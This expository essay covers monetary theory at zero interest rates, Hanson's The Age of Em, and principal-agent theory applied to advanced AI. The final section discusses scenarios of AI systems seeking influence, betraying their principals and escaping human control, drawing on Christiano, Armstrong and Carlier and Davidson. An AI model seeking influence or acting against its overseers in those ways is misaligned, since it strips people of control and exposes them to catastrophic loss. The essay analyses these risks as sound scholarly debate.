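Cochrane's alternative is the fiscal theory of the price level, in which prices adjust until the real value of government debt matches the budget surpluses people expect in the future. If expectations about surpluses are steady, inflation can be steady too, whatever the central bank does with reserves.

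Christiano (2017), in *Comment on Cochrane, "Michelson-Morley, Fisher and Occam"*, replied that the Fed had not given up reacting to inflation. From 2009 to 2011 forecasters consistently expected it to raise rates within about a year, and in the model, expecting normal policy later is enough to rule out the random jumps. Eggertsson and Woodford had predicted in 2003 that inflation would be constant while rates stayed at zero. Christiano adds that the model allows for random jumps but doesn't require them. This is a good defence of the model for the United States, but it is harder to believe that the Japanese spent twenty years expecting a return to normal. And because the theory is compatible with both quiet and volatile inflation, observing either one is only weak evidence for it.

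Reis (2017), commenting at the same conference, called the period "anything but a clean experiment", since huge shocks had hit the economy along with the change in policy. He also applied Cochrane's test to the fiscal theory. American debt had climbed and uncertainty about budgets had swung widely, yet inflation had stayed steady, even though several commentators around 2010 had predicted that the debt would cause it to rise. Cochrane's answer is that investors were willing to hold the debt at very low interest rates, which raised the value of future surpluses. Reis thought Cochrane refused to accept this kind of added explanation from others. The exchange counts against the old deflation spiral and the simple monetarist forecast, but it does little to decide between the remaining theories.

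### Why the same theory did well and badly

Krugman's prediction about money depends on a comparison any bank can make between two assets that pay no interest. It would hold even if households were impatient, forgetful or badly informed, as long as they expected the new money to be withdrawn later. The prediction about promises of distant interest rates assumes that households can borrow as much as they like, never worry about losing their income, and correctly work out the effects of an interest rate five years ahead. Both predictions appear in New Keynesian models, but the success of one is almost no evidence about the assumptions behind the other.

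Data from before 2008 could not expose the weak assumptions. Central banks were reacting to inflation and keeping real interest rates within bounds, and nobody had announced fixed rates for years ahead. Cochrane notes that the rival theories are hard to tell apart in normal times because interest rates and inflation move together in all of them. This is Haavelmo's problem of a factor that has hardly varied, so a model's good fit to the 1990s did not test those assumptions.

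The revisions mainly change the assumptions about households. McKay and colleagues gave them uncertain incomes and a limit on borrowing. A household that may hit that limit within five years has little use for a low rate after that, and won't spend the savings it keeps for emergencies to take advantage of it. In their model, a promise about a rate five years away has about 40% of the standard effect on current output, and a promise about a rate ten years away has almost none. Del Negro and colleagues got a weaker effect by assuming that households do not live forever. *Are Low Interest Rates Deflationary?* (García-Schmidt and Woodford, 2019) instead limits how far people reason about one another's future behaviour. In its model, a long commitment to low rates has neither implausibly strong effects nor the deflationary effects that some of Cochrane's reasoning suggests.

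Economists made these changes after seeing the failure, so the better fit does not yet count as a successful prediction. But there was evidence for the borrowing limit long before 2008. Surveys had shown that many families had almost no savings, so a sceptic who followed Hausman's advice to check a model's assumptions could already have questioned the effect of distant promises in 2003. The limit also improves the prediction of the multiplier, because people who can't borrow spend much of any extra income, which pushes the multiplier above one without any paradox of toil.

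### The inflation of 2021–23

American inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, and euro-area inflation passed 10% that autumn. The Fed had kept its rate near zero from March 2020 to March 2022 and bought bonds on a larger scale than ever. The signatories of the 2010 open letter to the Fed, who warned that its bond purchases risked inflation, might therefore seem to have been right but early.

However, the money had reached people by a different route. Congress approved about $5 trillion of pandemic support, much of it paid directly into the bank accounts of households and firms, and M2 grew by about 40% in two years. The letter was only about bond purchases, and a decade of low inflation had followed those. Krugman's prediction was conditional on a shortage of demand, and by 2021 demand exceeded what factories and ports could deliver. The theory gives no way to predict when such a shortage will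 end. Krugman himself misjudged this when he played down the danger of inflation from the $1.9 trillion package of early 2021, and he admitted in July 2022 that he had been wrong.

Later assessments disagree about what caused the surge in inflation. Bernanke and Blanchard concluded in 2023 that most of the early surge came from energy prices, food prices and shortages of particular goods, and little from an overheated labour market, although strong demand had helped to raise commodity prices. In the same year Claudio Borio and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements found that inflation had been higher in countries where broad money grew faster. They also found that money and prices are closely linked when inflation is high and hardly at all when it is low, which would make both the low inflation of the 2010s and the surge of 2021 less surprising. Cochrane blames government borrowing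 that people did not expect to be repaid from later budget surpluses. He had warned in 2018 that inflation would stay quiet only as long as the fiscal conditions supporting it lasted. The surge gave his theory some support, but under almost any theory a large stimulus raises prices when goods are scarce.

The episode also tested the spiral in the upward direction. When inflation peaked, the Fed's rate was still below 2%, and it stayed below inflation until the spring of 2023. If people expected the previous year's inflation to continue, the low real rate should have made inflation keep rising. Instead, inflation fell to about 3% by June 2023, helped by cheaper energy and recovering supply chains.

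## The Age of Em: a whole economy deduced from one assumed technology

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, assumed that engineers could copy human brains into computers, then used standard theory to work out what sort of economy the copies would live in. This was more ambitious than forecasting how ordinary households and banks would behave with interest rates at zero. The book makes hundreds of forecasts, on subjects ranging from wages and city sizes to cooling pipes and swear words. It is the most detailed attempt to apply standard theory to a technology nobody has built.

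### The premise

An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of one particular human brain. Engineers would scan the brain's cells and connections, then build a model that responds to signals as the original does. In the book's *Introduction*, Hanson says that one could talk to a good em and convince it to do useful jobs. Making ems would require cheap computers, very detailed scans and a model of each type of brain cell. In an interview with Horgan, *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson said that all three would probably exist within roughly a century. Engineers would not have to know how brains think, just as an emulator can run an old game on a new computer even if nobody understands the game's code. People could therefore copy, pause or erase an em, or change its speed, but could edit it only in minor ways.

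Hanson explains his other simplifying assumptions in a talk, also called *The Age of Em*. He assumes that many buyers and sellers compete, governments regulate little and nobody is in charge. He describes what would happen if people did as little as possible to prevent it, whether or not anyone would like the result. He also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when ems arrive.

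From this he deduces a world in which billions or trillions of ems live in a few hot, crowded cities, most of them copies of about a thousand exceptionally productive people. A typical em runs at about a thousand times human speed. It often splits off a "spur", a copy that works for a few hours and then ends or retires. Humans live on their investments. The era lasts a year or two in calendar time.

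Ems would be a new kind of agent and a new way of producing. But because each em is a copy of a person, Hanson can reuse research on human workers, which he could not do for an artificial mind of unknown design.

### Why wages would fall to the cost of hardware

Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people can do a certain job and that firms pay them $40 an hour. Firms do the most valuable work first, so each time the number of workers quadruples, the wage they will pay halves. Hardware rental and electricity to run an em at human speed cost $2.50 an hour.

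| Workers | Wage firms will pay | Gain from running one more em |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million | $40.00 | $37.50 |
| 4 million | $20.00 | $17.50 |
| 16 million | $10.00 | $7.50 |
| 64 million | $5.00 | $2.50 |
| 256 million | $2.50 | nothing |

As long as the wage is above $2.50, somebody gains by making another copy, so copying continues until there are 256 million workers. Better machinery would raise the wage firms are willing to pay, but more copies would then bring it back to $2.50. Demand therefore affects how many ems there are but not what each one earns, which depends on the cost of hardware. Each worker in the example earns a sixteenth of the old wage, although the workers together earn 16 times as much as before.

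Most differences in pay would disappear for the same reason. Lawyers now earn more than janitors partly because fewer people can do legal work. Copying an em lawyer would cost no more than copying an em janitor, so only the cost of training would still affect pay. Caplan's *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes Hanson's inference that ems would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than we do.

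The argument holds only if enough ems are willing to copy themselves and do not organise to avoid competing with one another. There must also be more than one original for each job, or a single clan (all the copies of one person) could hold out for a high price. Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned a thousand competing people and found a thousand useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of the hardware cost. In the example that means at most about $10, and a human who has to buy food and pay rent could not compete at that wage.

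### Why the economy would double every month

The world economy now doubles about every 15 years. Factories can make machines much faster than that, but machines need people to work with them. The Cobb-Douglas formula shows the problem:

output = machines^(1/3) × workers^(2/3)

Doubling the machines while the number of workers stays the same raises output by only 26%. If factories can also make workers, by building computers that run ems, they can double both, and output doubles too. The speed of growth then depends on how quickly the economy can duplicate its equipment.

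Hanson estimates this in two ways, the first based on manufacturing. He says machine shops and factories take about one to three months to make machines equal in quantity and value to their own. Some 3D printers can print half of their own parts in three days. If the other half took ten times as long, a printer could reproduce itself in about five weeks. But a printer does not mine metal, generate power or make computer chips, and the workers in this economy run on chips. A new chip factory takes years to build, so the speed of a machine shop may be a poor guide to the speed of the slowest part of the process.

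The second estimate uses history. By Hanson's figures, the economy doubled every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every 1,000 years when they were farmers and every 15 years since industrialization. Growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Another jump of either size would give a doubling time of three to twelve weeks. The book estimates one week to one month by this method, and a 1998 abstract in Hanson's *The Economics of Science Fiction* gives one month to four years. Two past jumps are too few to show which range is right. The same page describes a growth model of Hanson's in which machine intelligence speeds up growth by "an order of magnitude or more". A tenfold increase would mean a doubling every 18 months. Hanson assumes a doubling time of one month for the rest of the book, which requires growth to speed up 180-fold.

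His colleague Bryan Caplan called this the book's "single craziest claim". He argues in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that zoning laws, scarce resources and hundreds of other bottlenecks would slow growth. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that the same argument would have ruled out the earlier jumps, and that a city or nation that cleared the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin* that the obstacles multiply as change gets faster, and that a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling would be generous even if ems existed. He later wrote in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* that the economy will never double even in a year.

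The history of nuclear power supports Caplan on delays, since tighter safety rules helped make reactors much slower to build than forecasters expected. An economy that doubles every month is 4,096 times as large after a year, and any input that cannot grow nearly as fast will hold it back. But a list of bottlenecks does not justify odds of a million to one, or the word "never". The argument that growth would speed up if factories could make workers is much stronger than the argument for any particular rate.

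### How good a precedent pre-industrial wages are

Hanson points out that almost all humans earned near-subsistence wages until a few hundred years ago. Thomas Malthus gave the usual explanation in 1798. As Sharp, Strulik and Weisdorf describe it, higher incomes lead to more births and fewer deaths, and the larger population then earns less per person because additional labour adds less and less to output. *The Logic of the Malthusian* defines the subsistence income as the one at which births equal deaths, which can be well above what a person needs to stay alive.

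In 2011 Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor tested Malthus's theory by comparing countries in the years 1, 1000 and 1500. As the theory predicts, places with better land or an earlier start in farming had denser populations but not noticeably higher incomes, though income estimates for those years involve a lot of guesswork.

The Black Death provides a more direct test. It killed between a third and a half of England's people in 1348 and 1349. Parliament tried to hold wages at their old level, but over the following century labourers' real wages roughly doubled, then fell again as the population recovered. DeLong (2021), summarising work by Gregory Clark, reports that English wages and population moved along one stable curve from 1280 to 1640. The pattern then broke, and by 1800 wages were a third higher than in 1640 even though the population had doubled. Richer families later had fewer children,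 which contradicts the theory's assumption about births.

These records support the idea that wages fall when high pay increases the supply of workers. They are much weaker evidence of how far or how fast em wages would fall. A new copy can start work at once, whereas a child takes more than a decade to become a worker. An English labourer's wage also depended on how many children people chose to have, while an em's would depend on the price of hardware. According to *The Malthusian Trap*, late marriage and celibacy held down births, and the subsistence income differed between countries.

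The education reformer Neerav Kingsland suggested that copying oneself might become taboo. Hanson answered that taboos against having children had not prevented low productivity and pay before industrialization. Differences between countries show that those taboos had some effect, but ems could rely on them less. When people in a village marry late, its neighbours can't easily replace the missing workers, whereas if 999 em clans refuse to make copies, one remaining clan can supply a whole occupation in an afternoon. In Alvin Roth's market experiment, fair-minded buyers also could not hold the price down.

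A law against copying would have a better chance of keeping wages up. Hanson accepts that strong global regulation could do this, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. The wage forecast therefore holds up fairly well whatever ems want, but it depends on governments allowing copying. Caplan also accepts the forecast. He calls the Malthusian model a colossal failure for biological humans over the past few centuries, but says it finally applies once people can copy minds like software.

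### Whether social science can reach so far

The physicist Richard Jones accepted the book's physics but doubted almost everything else in it. Hanson quotes his objections at length in *Age of Em Criticism*. Jones did not think knowledge of human nature and societies was robust enough to support predictions about post-human ones. He noted that Hanson was often unable to make firm predictions, and that few forager societies had survived long enough for anyone to record their values. Hanson replied that economists see their theory as applying to past and distant societies with different technology, and that anthropologists think they can understand the cultures they visit. He preferred relying on experts in each field to relying on a physicist's general scepticism.

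Economists who study medieval villages usually have some records before they start and can revise a model that fits badly. People in all those societies also had bodies, grew old and could not copy themselves. In the experiments on rats and in small-scale societies, theory did better on constraints than on motives, which suggests a compromise between Jones and Hanson. By that standard, Jones's doubts apply little to the forecast about wages, but more to forecasts about em religion or romance.

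Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who admired the book, questioned Hanson's confidence in futurism. Hanson had cited several examples of successful forecasting, including predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later. Alexander (2016), in *Book Review*, judged only eight of Watkins's 28 predictions even somewhat correct. Watkins correctly predicted telephone calls to anywhere in the world, but he also predicted strawberries as large as apples and an alphabet without C, X or Q. Hanson's other examples were mostly predictions of simple quantities 10 to 30 years ahead.

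In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson said little about past futurists. He claimed expertise on what would happen if cheap ems arrived, but less on how likely that was. This does not fully answer Alexander, because some of Watkins's mistakes were about consequences. For example, Watkins expected people to drop inefficient letters from the alphabet. Alexander thought Hanson made a similar assumption when he predicted that competition would lead ems to adopt better institutions, such as the prediction markets Hanson had promoted for decades with mixed success.

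Hanson also has a defence that doesn't depend on anyone's record. He told Horgan that if the future is important enough for a hundred books about possible scenarios, then each scenario with at least a 1% chance is worth a book, and that ems meet this standard. This is a good reason to write the book, but a scenario that meets the standard could still have a 99% chance of not happening, and the amount of detail in the book is not evidence that it will.

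### Who gets copied

Caplan's main complaint was about the motives Hanson gives ems. Hanson often argues that ems will do what people do in the same situation, yet he also expects nearly all ems to be copies of a tiny, carefully selected group. Caplan asked why employers would not select the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, and treat the copies as slaves. In *Robin's Turing Test* he argues that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners needn't spend resources on frightening them.

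Hanson answered that the most productive people today are not like that. He said research on motivating workers finds threats of pain useful mainly for routine physical labour. Caplan objected that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He cited Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, feared execution and built a bomb quickly. That is only one case, and other things may have motivated them too. Hanson makes a better point in *Caplan Debate Status*, which is that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either have to expect decent treatment or die against their will. This makes it harder to start with slaves, though it gives later copies less protection.

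Alexander expected employers to go further and alter the ems. He imagined employers using the equivalent of stimulant drugs, or controlling ems' sense of reward, until ems could think of nothing but their task. Hanson replied that breaks make people more productive, that a wandering mind can notice problems, and that office politics rewards those who manage relationships. His evidence again comes from human workers, and it becomes less relevant the more anyone can edit the ems.

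Some of the results depend on this dispute much more than others. In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson lists several that he thinks hold whoever is right, including low wages, fast growth and the use of short-lived spurs. He seems right about wages. If owners keep the earnings of enslaved ems, a firm in the earlier example will still pay about $2.50 an hour, because an owner who asks for $5 will lose the work to another owner's copies. Forecasts about friendship, identity or politics among ems would mostly be wrong if Caplan were right.

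Human safety also depends on it. Hanson hopes ems will leave human property alone because both groups rely on the same legal system. Caplan calculated that if each generation of human-like ems had a 0.5% chance of seizing everything, the chance over one calendar year would be about 40%, because so many generations would pass. Hanson replied that he had offered only "a reasonable hope".

### Five random pages

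Caplan (2016) estimated that if ems were docile slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong. He put Hanson at the 20th percentile of social scientists for accuracy and at the 99th for the number of forecasts. Hanson replied that he could not see how most of the details depended on docility, and he challenged Caplan to check five random pages.

In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to choose five pages (189, 216, 241, 304 and 336) from the chapters on economics, organisation and sociology, and commented on 23 passages. He agreed, for example, that few humans could earn wages competing with ems. He doubted that ems would gather in huge cities, since working from home had barely changed where people live. He rejected most of what the book said about clans, because he expected ems to be robot-like and to belong to their owners' teams. He concluded that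 the book was "only 80% wrong".

Hanson counted differently in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*. He set aside four passages: two he thought Caplan had misread, one that depended on the meaning of a word, and one Caplan had said he couldn't judge. Caplan disputed 12 of the remaining 19, or 63%. Six of those disputes came from the assumption that ems are robot-like. Hanson counted those six in his own favour and got an error rate of 31%. It seems fairer to leave them out, since whether ems would be docile was the question at issue. That gives six errors in 13 passages, or 46%. Caplan had also called three of the seven passages he accepted "very vague".

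Choosing pages at random was a good idea, because critics usually pick the claims they find weakest. But ems do not exist, so nobody could check the passages against an outcome. Hanson had asked how well he had applied standard theory, and Caplan mostly gave his own opinion of what ems would be like. The exercise measures how far two economists in the same department disagree after granting the same technology. They disagreed about roughly half of what they could judge, even leaving aside the dispute over docility, which is a reason to be cautious about the book's details.

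### The premise in late 2026

Hanson's forecast depends on ems arriving well before other AI can replace human workers, a condition he put in the title of his 1994 paper, "If Uploads Come First". To support this assumption, he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own field had come in 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10% of the way to human ability. At that rate, the full distance would take two to four centuries. Alexander objected in 2016 that published surveys of AI researchers gave less than 50 years, and that Hanson had not asked any neuroscientists how long brain emulation would take. He added that engineers had built cars and aeroplanes without copying muscles or birds. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2016) also listed the assumption that human-level intelligence is hard to build in other ways among the book's most uncertain.

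By late 2026, AI programs that were not copied from human brains were doing a great deal of skilled work, while human brain emulation was still far off. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, reports that the most advanced simulation of a whole organism is of a tiny worm, and that it can move but cannot learn. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a fruit fly's brain but not yet a mouse's. Scanning one human brain with electron microscopes would cost roughly $100 billion at current prices, though a newer method might reduce that to about $4 billion. The rules by which connections between brain cells change over hours and days are still largely unknown, and an em needs them to learn a job. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away.

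The cost of running an em also matters, because it sets the wage. The memo estimates that one em at human speed would need 10,000 to 40,000 advanced AI chips. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, an em that needs 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour. The wage argument still holds at that price, but it implies nobody would hire an em for ordinary work until computing became about a thousand times cheaper.

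Before the recent progress in AI, Hanson had become more confident. The first edition said that the analysis should be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if its key assumptions held, and to at least 10% overall. In a later post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, he raised the overall figure to 80%. He argued that ems would run on the same hardware as AI, that evolved brains integrate their knowledge better than written software does, and that the book would still be relevant if ems earned only 10% of world income. He called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to invent an AI that quickly surpassed everything else. But progress spread across many teams could also undermine the forecast if it came before ems did.

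Hanson originally gave the book a 30% chance of being a useful guide if its assumptions hold, and a 10% chance overall. If the analysis is useless unless those assumptions hold, the two figures imply a one-in-three chance that they do. A reader who accepts the 30% but now gives the assumptions a 2% chance should give the book about a 0.6% chance of being a useful guide. That lower estimate doesn't affect whether the book's deductions follow from its assumptions. Hanson's forecast is conditional, so if ems never come, nobody will learn whether it was right.

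Some of the deductions also depend on whether ems or human-level AI arrives first. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson supposes that ordinary AI is three centuries away, or 20 doublings of the economy at the current pace, and that ems arrive halfway there. The remaining ten doublings would take ten months in an economy that doubles monthly, which is long enough for a whole era at em speeds. If AI has already reached human level when ems arrive, the same reasoning leaves no doublings for an em era. Ems would also have to compete with AI on price, so their wages could fall below subsistence, which for an em is the cost of the hardware it runs on.

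The wage and growth arguments do not depend on brain emulation, and in his talk Hanson applied them to robots of any kind. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes much the same argument about AI. But an em can by definition do any desk work that the person it was copied from could do, while AI takes over jobs bit by bit. Hanson's 1998 growth model allows for this. At first machines mostly complement people, and wages rise. For example, if software can do nine-tenths of an architect's work, the architect who does the remaining tenth may earn more than before. Wages fall only later, when machines can replace people in most jobs.

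## Principal-agent theory applied to advanced AI

Unlike an em, an AI program trained from scratch is not a copy of a person, so research on human workers may not apply to it. Principal-agent theory might still apply, because it assumes very little about the worker. It concerns a principal who hires an agent to do a job and can't see everything the agent knows or does. Economists have used it to study tenant farmers, company managers and people with insurance. In 2019 Hanson used it to argue against a forecast of disaster from AI, and the resulting dispute was largely about whether anyone can use the theory to draw conclusions about advanced AI.

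### The price of effort nobody can see

Suppose a firm hires a contractor for a job that either succeeds or fails. Hard work costs the contractor the equivalent of $10 and gives an 80% chance of success. If the contractor does nothing, the chance is still 40%. The firm sees only the result, so the best it can do is pay a bonus for success. It can't fine the contractor for failure because the contractor has no money to take, a condition economists call limited liability.

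Working raises the contractor's chance of the bonus by 40 percentage points, and that has to be worth at least $10, so the bonus must be at least $25. The lecture notes *Microeconomics 2* (2012) derive the general formulas. If effort costs c and raises the chance of success from q to p, then:

smallest bonus = c / (p − q)

rent = c × q / (p − q)

A contractor who works can expect 80% of $25, or $20, which is $10 more than the effort costs. This $10 is an agency rent, the amount an agent earns above the minimum needed to hire it. It equals what an idle contractor could expect to collect by luck. Competition doesn't remove the rent in this model, because a rival who offered to do the job for a $15 bonus would have no reason to work. The rent would disappear if contractors could pay $10 up front for the job, but they have no money.

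The rent depends heavily on q, the chance that the job succeeds without any effort:

| Chance of success without effort | Smallest bonus | Expected pay | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $12.50 | $10 | $0 |
| 40% | $25 | $20 | $10 |
| 70% | $100 | $80 | $70 |

In every row, the effort costs the same and a contractor who works succeeds 80% of the time. The rent rises sevenfold between the last two rows because success has become weak evidence of work. Better evidence lowers the rent. Suppose the firm adds a crude inspection that a contractor who works is twice as likely to pass as one who doesn't, and pays only if the contractor passes the inspection and the result is good. The rent then falls from $70 to about $8, by the formula in the lecture notes.

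The firm may also decide that effort is too expensive. If success is worth $500, raising its chance from 70% to 80% adds $50 of value for $10 of effort. But the firm would have to pay the contractor $80 to get that effort, so it pays nothing and lets the contractor idle. Together they get $350 instead of the $390 they could have had.

The loss can be much larger than that. Balmaceda, Balseiro and colleagues (2010), in *The cost of moral hazard and limited liability in the principal-agent problem*, proved that under standard conditions the best possible total value can be up to *n* times the actual value, where *n* is the number of effort levels the agent can choose from. With two levels, up to half the value can be lost, and with ten levels, up to nine-tenths. These are worst cases, and they grow more severe as the agent has more discretion. But the principal's revenue in this model is never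 negative, so the loss is always a forgone gain, and the agent cannot ruin the principal's business.

### Hanson's argument against Christiano

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described how AI might go wrong without a sudden takeover. In the first part of his scenario, machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure. An AI system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether Alice would make a good leader. Companies end up profiting by manipulating customers, and police forces reduce complaints while giving people a false sense of security. In the second part, some AI systems come to seek influence, because such systems tend to spread. Eventually many of them fail together and people can't recover control.

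Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treated Christiano's prediction as a claim about agents. Hanson thought that people who delegate twice as much plausibly gain about twice as much and lose about twice as much to agency problems. Christiano seemed to be predicting that the losses would outgrow the gains until people were far worse off than before. Hanson knew of no support for this in the research on agency. Economists had found that agency is harder when more is hidden, when results are noisier, when agents are harder to replace and when agents can easily coordinate. They had not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things equal. Their models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting rents and failures are usually "limited and modest".

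Hanson's example is a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to run the kingdom. He suspected that the child would, on average, do better with more capable advisers. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to be radically different must argue for that view against a literature of some 234,000 papers.

Some of the conditions on Hanson's own list may well get worse with AI. Copies of one program might coordinate more easily than human employees, and people may find it harder to follow how an AI system did its work. Other conditions could improve, since an employer can record everything a program types and switch to a competitor's program in minutes. The theory helps identify these conditions, but the table above shows how much the result depends on their exact values.

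### Children who were deposed

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, answered with examples of real child rulers in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (Armstrong, 2019). Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, the chief administrator removed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argued that economists study agents where courts and rivals punish the worst behaviour. In politics, where agents can sometimes take control of the courts, they have often betrayed their principals completely. Hanson's conclusion therefore depends on institutions being able to restrain powerful AI systems, and Armstrong thought people could not count on that.

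Armstrong's examples of child rulers deposed by their advisers show that an agent can leave a principal much worse off than having no agent, an outcome the hidden-effort model leaves out. They don't show how often advisers depose child rulers. One reader pointed out that the rate should be compared with the rate for adult rulers. If advisers overthrow both equally often, a large gap in ability between principal and agent may not matter much, but nobody in the discussion had the figures.

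Another reader noticed that Hanson's statement that the literature "has not found" smarter agents to be more problematic would also be true if nobody had looked. Even an infinitely intelligent contractor in the example would have only two options, to work or to idle. Perfect rationality in these models means choosing correctly from a list that the economist wrote, whereas a very capable agent in the real world could also think of options that nobody had listed.

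### What the models leave out

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, examined the literature in more detail and consulted several economists who work on contracts. They first asked Christiano whether the scenario required unusually high rents, and he said it did not. AI systems could gain more and more influence over the future by earning ordinary rents for a long time, and the damage would come later from how they used that influence. If an employee saves up, buys a gun and shoots the employer, the employer's loss is far greater than the rent, which was only the money the employee saved. Agency models estimate how much an agent can earn, but not the harm it can later do with those earnings.

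Carlier and Davidson conceded that Hanson's reading was reasonable, since the original text could suggest that delegation itself would make people poorer. They also considered an older scenario, associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI system causes a catastrophe while doing the job it was given. In Stuart Russell's example, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. It finds a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. The agency loss in this scenario would be enormous, so Hanson's argument ought to apply.

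They thought it did not, because almost all agency models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas the danger in the example is that nobody had thought of the catalyst. The models also rarely have an agent more capable than the principal. After a long search, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models assume that a court will enforce any contract. The results are also brittle, changing a great deal when an assumption changes a little, as the rents in the table do.

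They gave enforcement less weight than Armstrong had, arguing that people who could not enforce agreements with AI systems would soon notice and stop using them. This argument holds if the trouble starts while the systems are still weak, but not if agents behave well until they are strong enough to act without permission, as Christiano's influence-seeking systems might.

Carlier and Davidson still saw some use for the theory. They expected rents to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor. They also expected rents to fall as competition increases, because anyone can copy a program, while training a person takes years. They thought economists could model this, but that the results would vary by task.

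### Hanson's rejoinder

Hanson replied in the comments that critics make thousands of complaints of this kind about economics. Critics can call any theory "brittle" or "limited", so the words are no reason to dismiss a particular one. He added that real principals are constantly unaware of things their agents might do. If this unawareness made the standard models miss a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had plenty of opportunity to publish better ones.

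He was right about the two words. A critic who says only that conclusions depend on assumptions has said nothing about AI. But most of Carlier and Davidson's points named specific assumptions that bear directly on Hanson's conclusion, and it matters which assumption is in doubt. In the hidden-effort model, raising c from $10 to $11 changes the rent by a tenth, but if the contractor has a third option, the rent may no longer measure the loss at all.

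Suppose the contractor can also sell the firm's customer records for $1,000, which would cost the firm $50,000. A $25 bonus will not prevent this. If the firm knows about the option, it can avoid the loss by locking up the records, leaving the contractor a rent of at least $1,000, or doing the job itself. Otherwise it loses the full $50,000. The original model did not include stealing among the contractor's options, so its modest losses were not a prediction that contractors don't steal. A model would be evidence against disaster if it allowed the agent to ruin the principal and still found that the agent did not.

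The example also shows why such models may not teach much. The $50,000 loss is the number assumed at the start. Economists told Carlier and Davidson that the conclusions of models with unaware principals tend to follow almost immediately from the assumptions. Hanson answered that supply and demand is just as simple and still useful. But supply and demand connects quantities that people can measure. The disputed quantity here is the chance that an AI system will find a catastrophic action nobody foresaw, and economists have to assume a value for it.

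Economists who do allow for more powerful agents get varied results. In Garrett, Georgiadis and colleagues' *Optimal Technology Design* (2023), the agent designs the production process before the principal offers a contract. If the most the job can produce is 1, principal and agent each end up with 1/e, or about 0.37. That is a large loss, but the principal still gains from hiring the agent. A 2023 model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes, who also worked on the first paper, has a much worse outcome. Its machines can produce either goods for people or more machines, and buyers can't perfectly distinguish good machines from "mutants" that multiply faster. The mutants take over and human consumption falls to zero. Economic models can therefore end in disaster if their assumptions allow it, but this doesn't make disaster likely, since the mutants are also an assumption.

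Hanson's better evidence is the historical record of delegation. People have always hired agents who knew more than they did, such as doctors and bankers, and most have gained from it even though they couldn't list everything an agent might do to them. Employers can guard against theft with locks without imagining each way it could happen. However, human agents have roughly the same abilities as the people who watch them, and other people can arrest them. The record is therefore a good reason to expect modest losses from AI systems that people can still monitor and replace, but a much weaker reason to expect modest losses from systems that people can't. Even if the burden of argument lies with those who expect something unusual, they can meet part of it by pointing to this difference between human agents and AI systems that people can't control.

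### Whether AI systems behave like textbook agents

The theory also assumes an agent that has goals and responds to incentives. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that developers build AI systems to achieve objectives, much as economists assume people do, and that some experiments found language models choosing as if they maximised expected utility. But they caution against simply substituting AI for workers in economic models. A developer can't specify a reward for every situation in advance, just as an employer can't write a complete contract, so nobody can be sure what objective a trained system is pursuing. Evidence also goes out of date quickly. In an earlier version of the chapter, Hadfield and Koh cited a finding that the best model of 2024 scored only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic reasoning, which is no guide to the models of late 2026.

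They also note that most people dislike work, whereas developers could design AI systems that don't. In the formula, c would then be zero and so would the rent, whatever the values of p and q. The hidden-effort model would predict no agency problem, even for a system that was energetically pursuing the wrong goal. Dislike of work is central to the theory of employment but may have little to do with the dangers of AI.

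Effort does have a cost when the agent is a company that pays for computing. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* considers AI providers that might cut corners because customers can't cheaply check quality. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) study an agent that secretly chooses which language model to use and how much text the model may generate while working. The customer sees only the quality of the result and pays the agent a share of its value. Each model is worth using only if the agent's share is at least some minimum, t. If only one model is available, the customer's best offer is the square root of t, so if t is 4%, the customer should offer 20%. With two models, the agent may suddenly switch to the better one when the agent's share passes a threshold.

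Sreenivas and Larson estimated the cost and quality curves from real language models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. They then let two simple learning programs play the customer and the agent, and the programs settled close to the predicted contract. This is encouraging for the mathematics, but both programs were built only to maximise the payoffs in the model, so the experiment did not test whether a language model cares about its share.

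*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) compared language models' choices with those predicted for a selfish agent. A model could answer an easy question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and pay a fee to discover a danger facing its partner. Discovering the danger won the team a prize of 1, and the model received a stated share of it. A selfish agent should pay the fee once its share exceeds 0.35 plus the fee, so with a fee of 0.10 it should switch at 0.45. Across nine fees, the share at which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol switched differed from the prediction by only 0.013 on average. The average difference for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra was 0.024.

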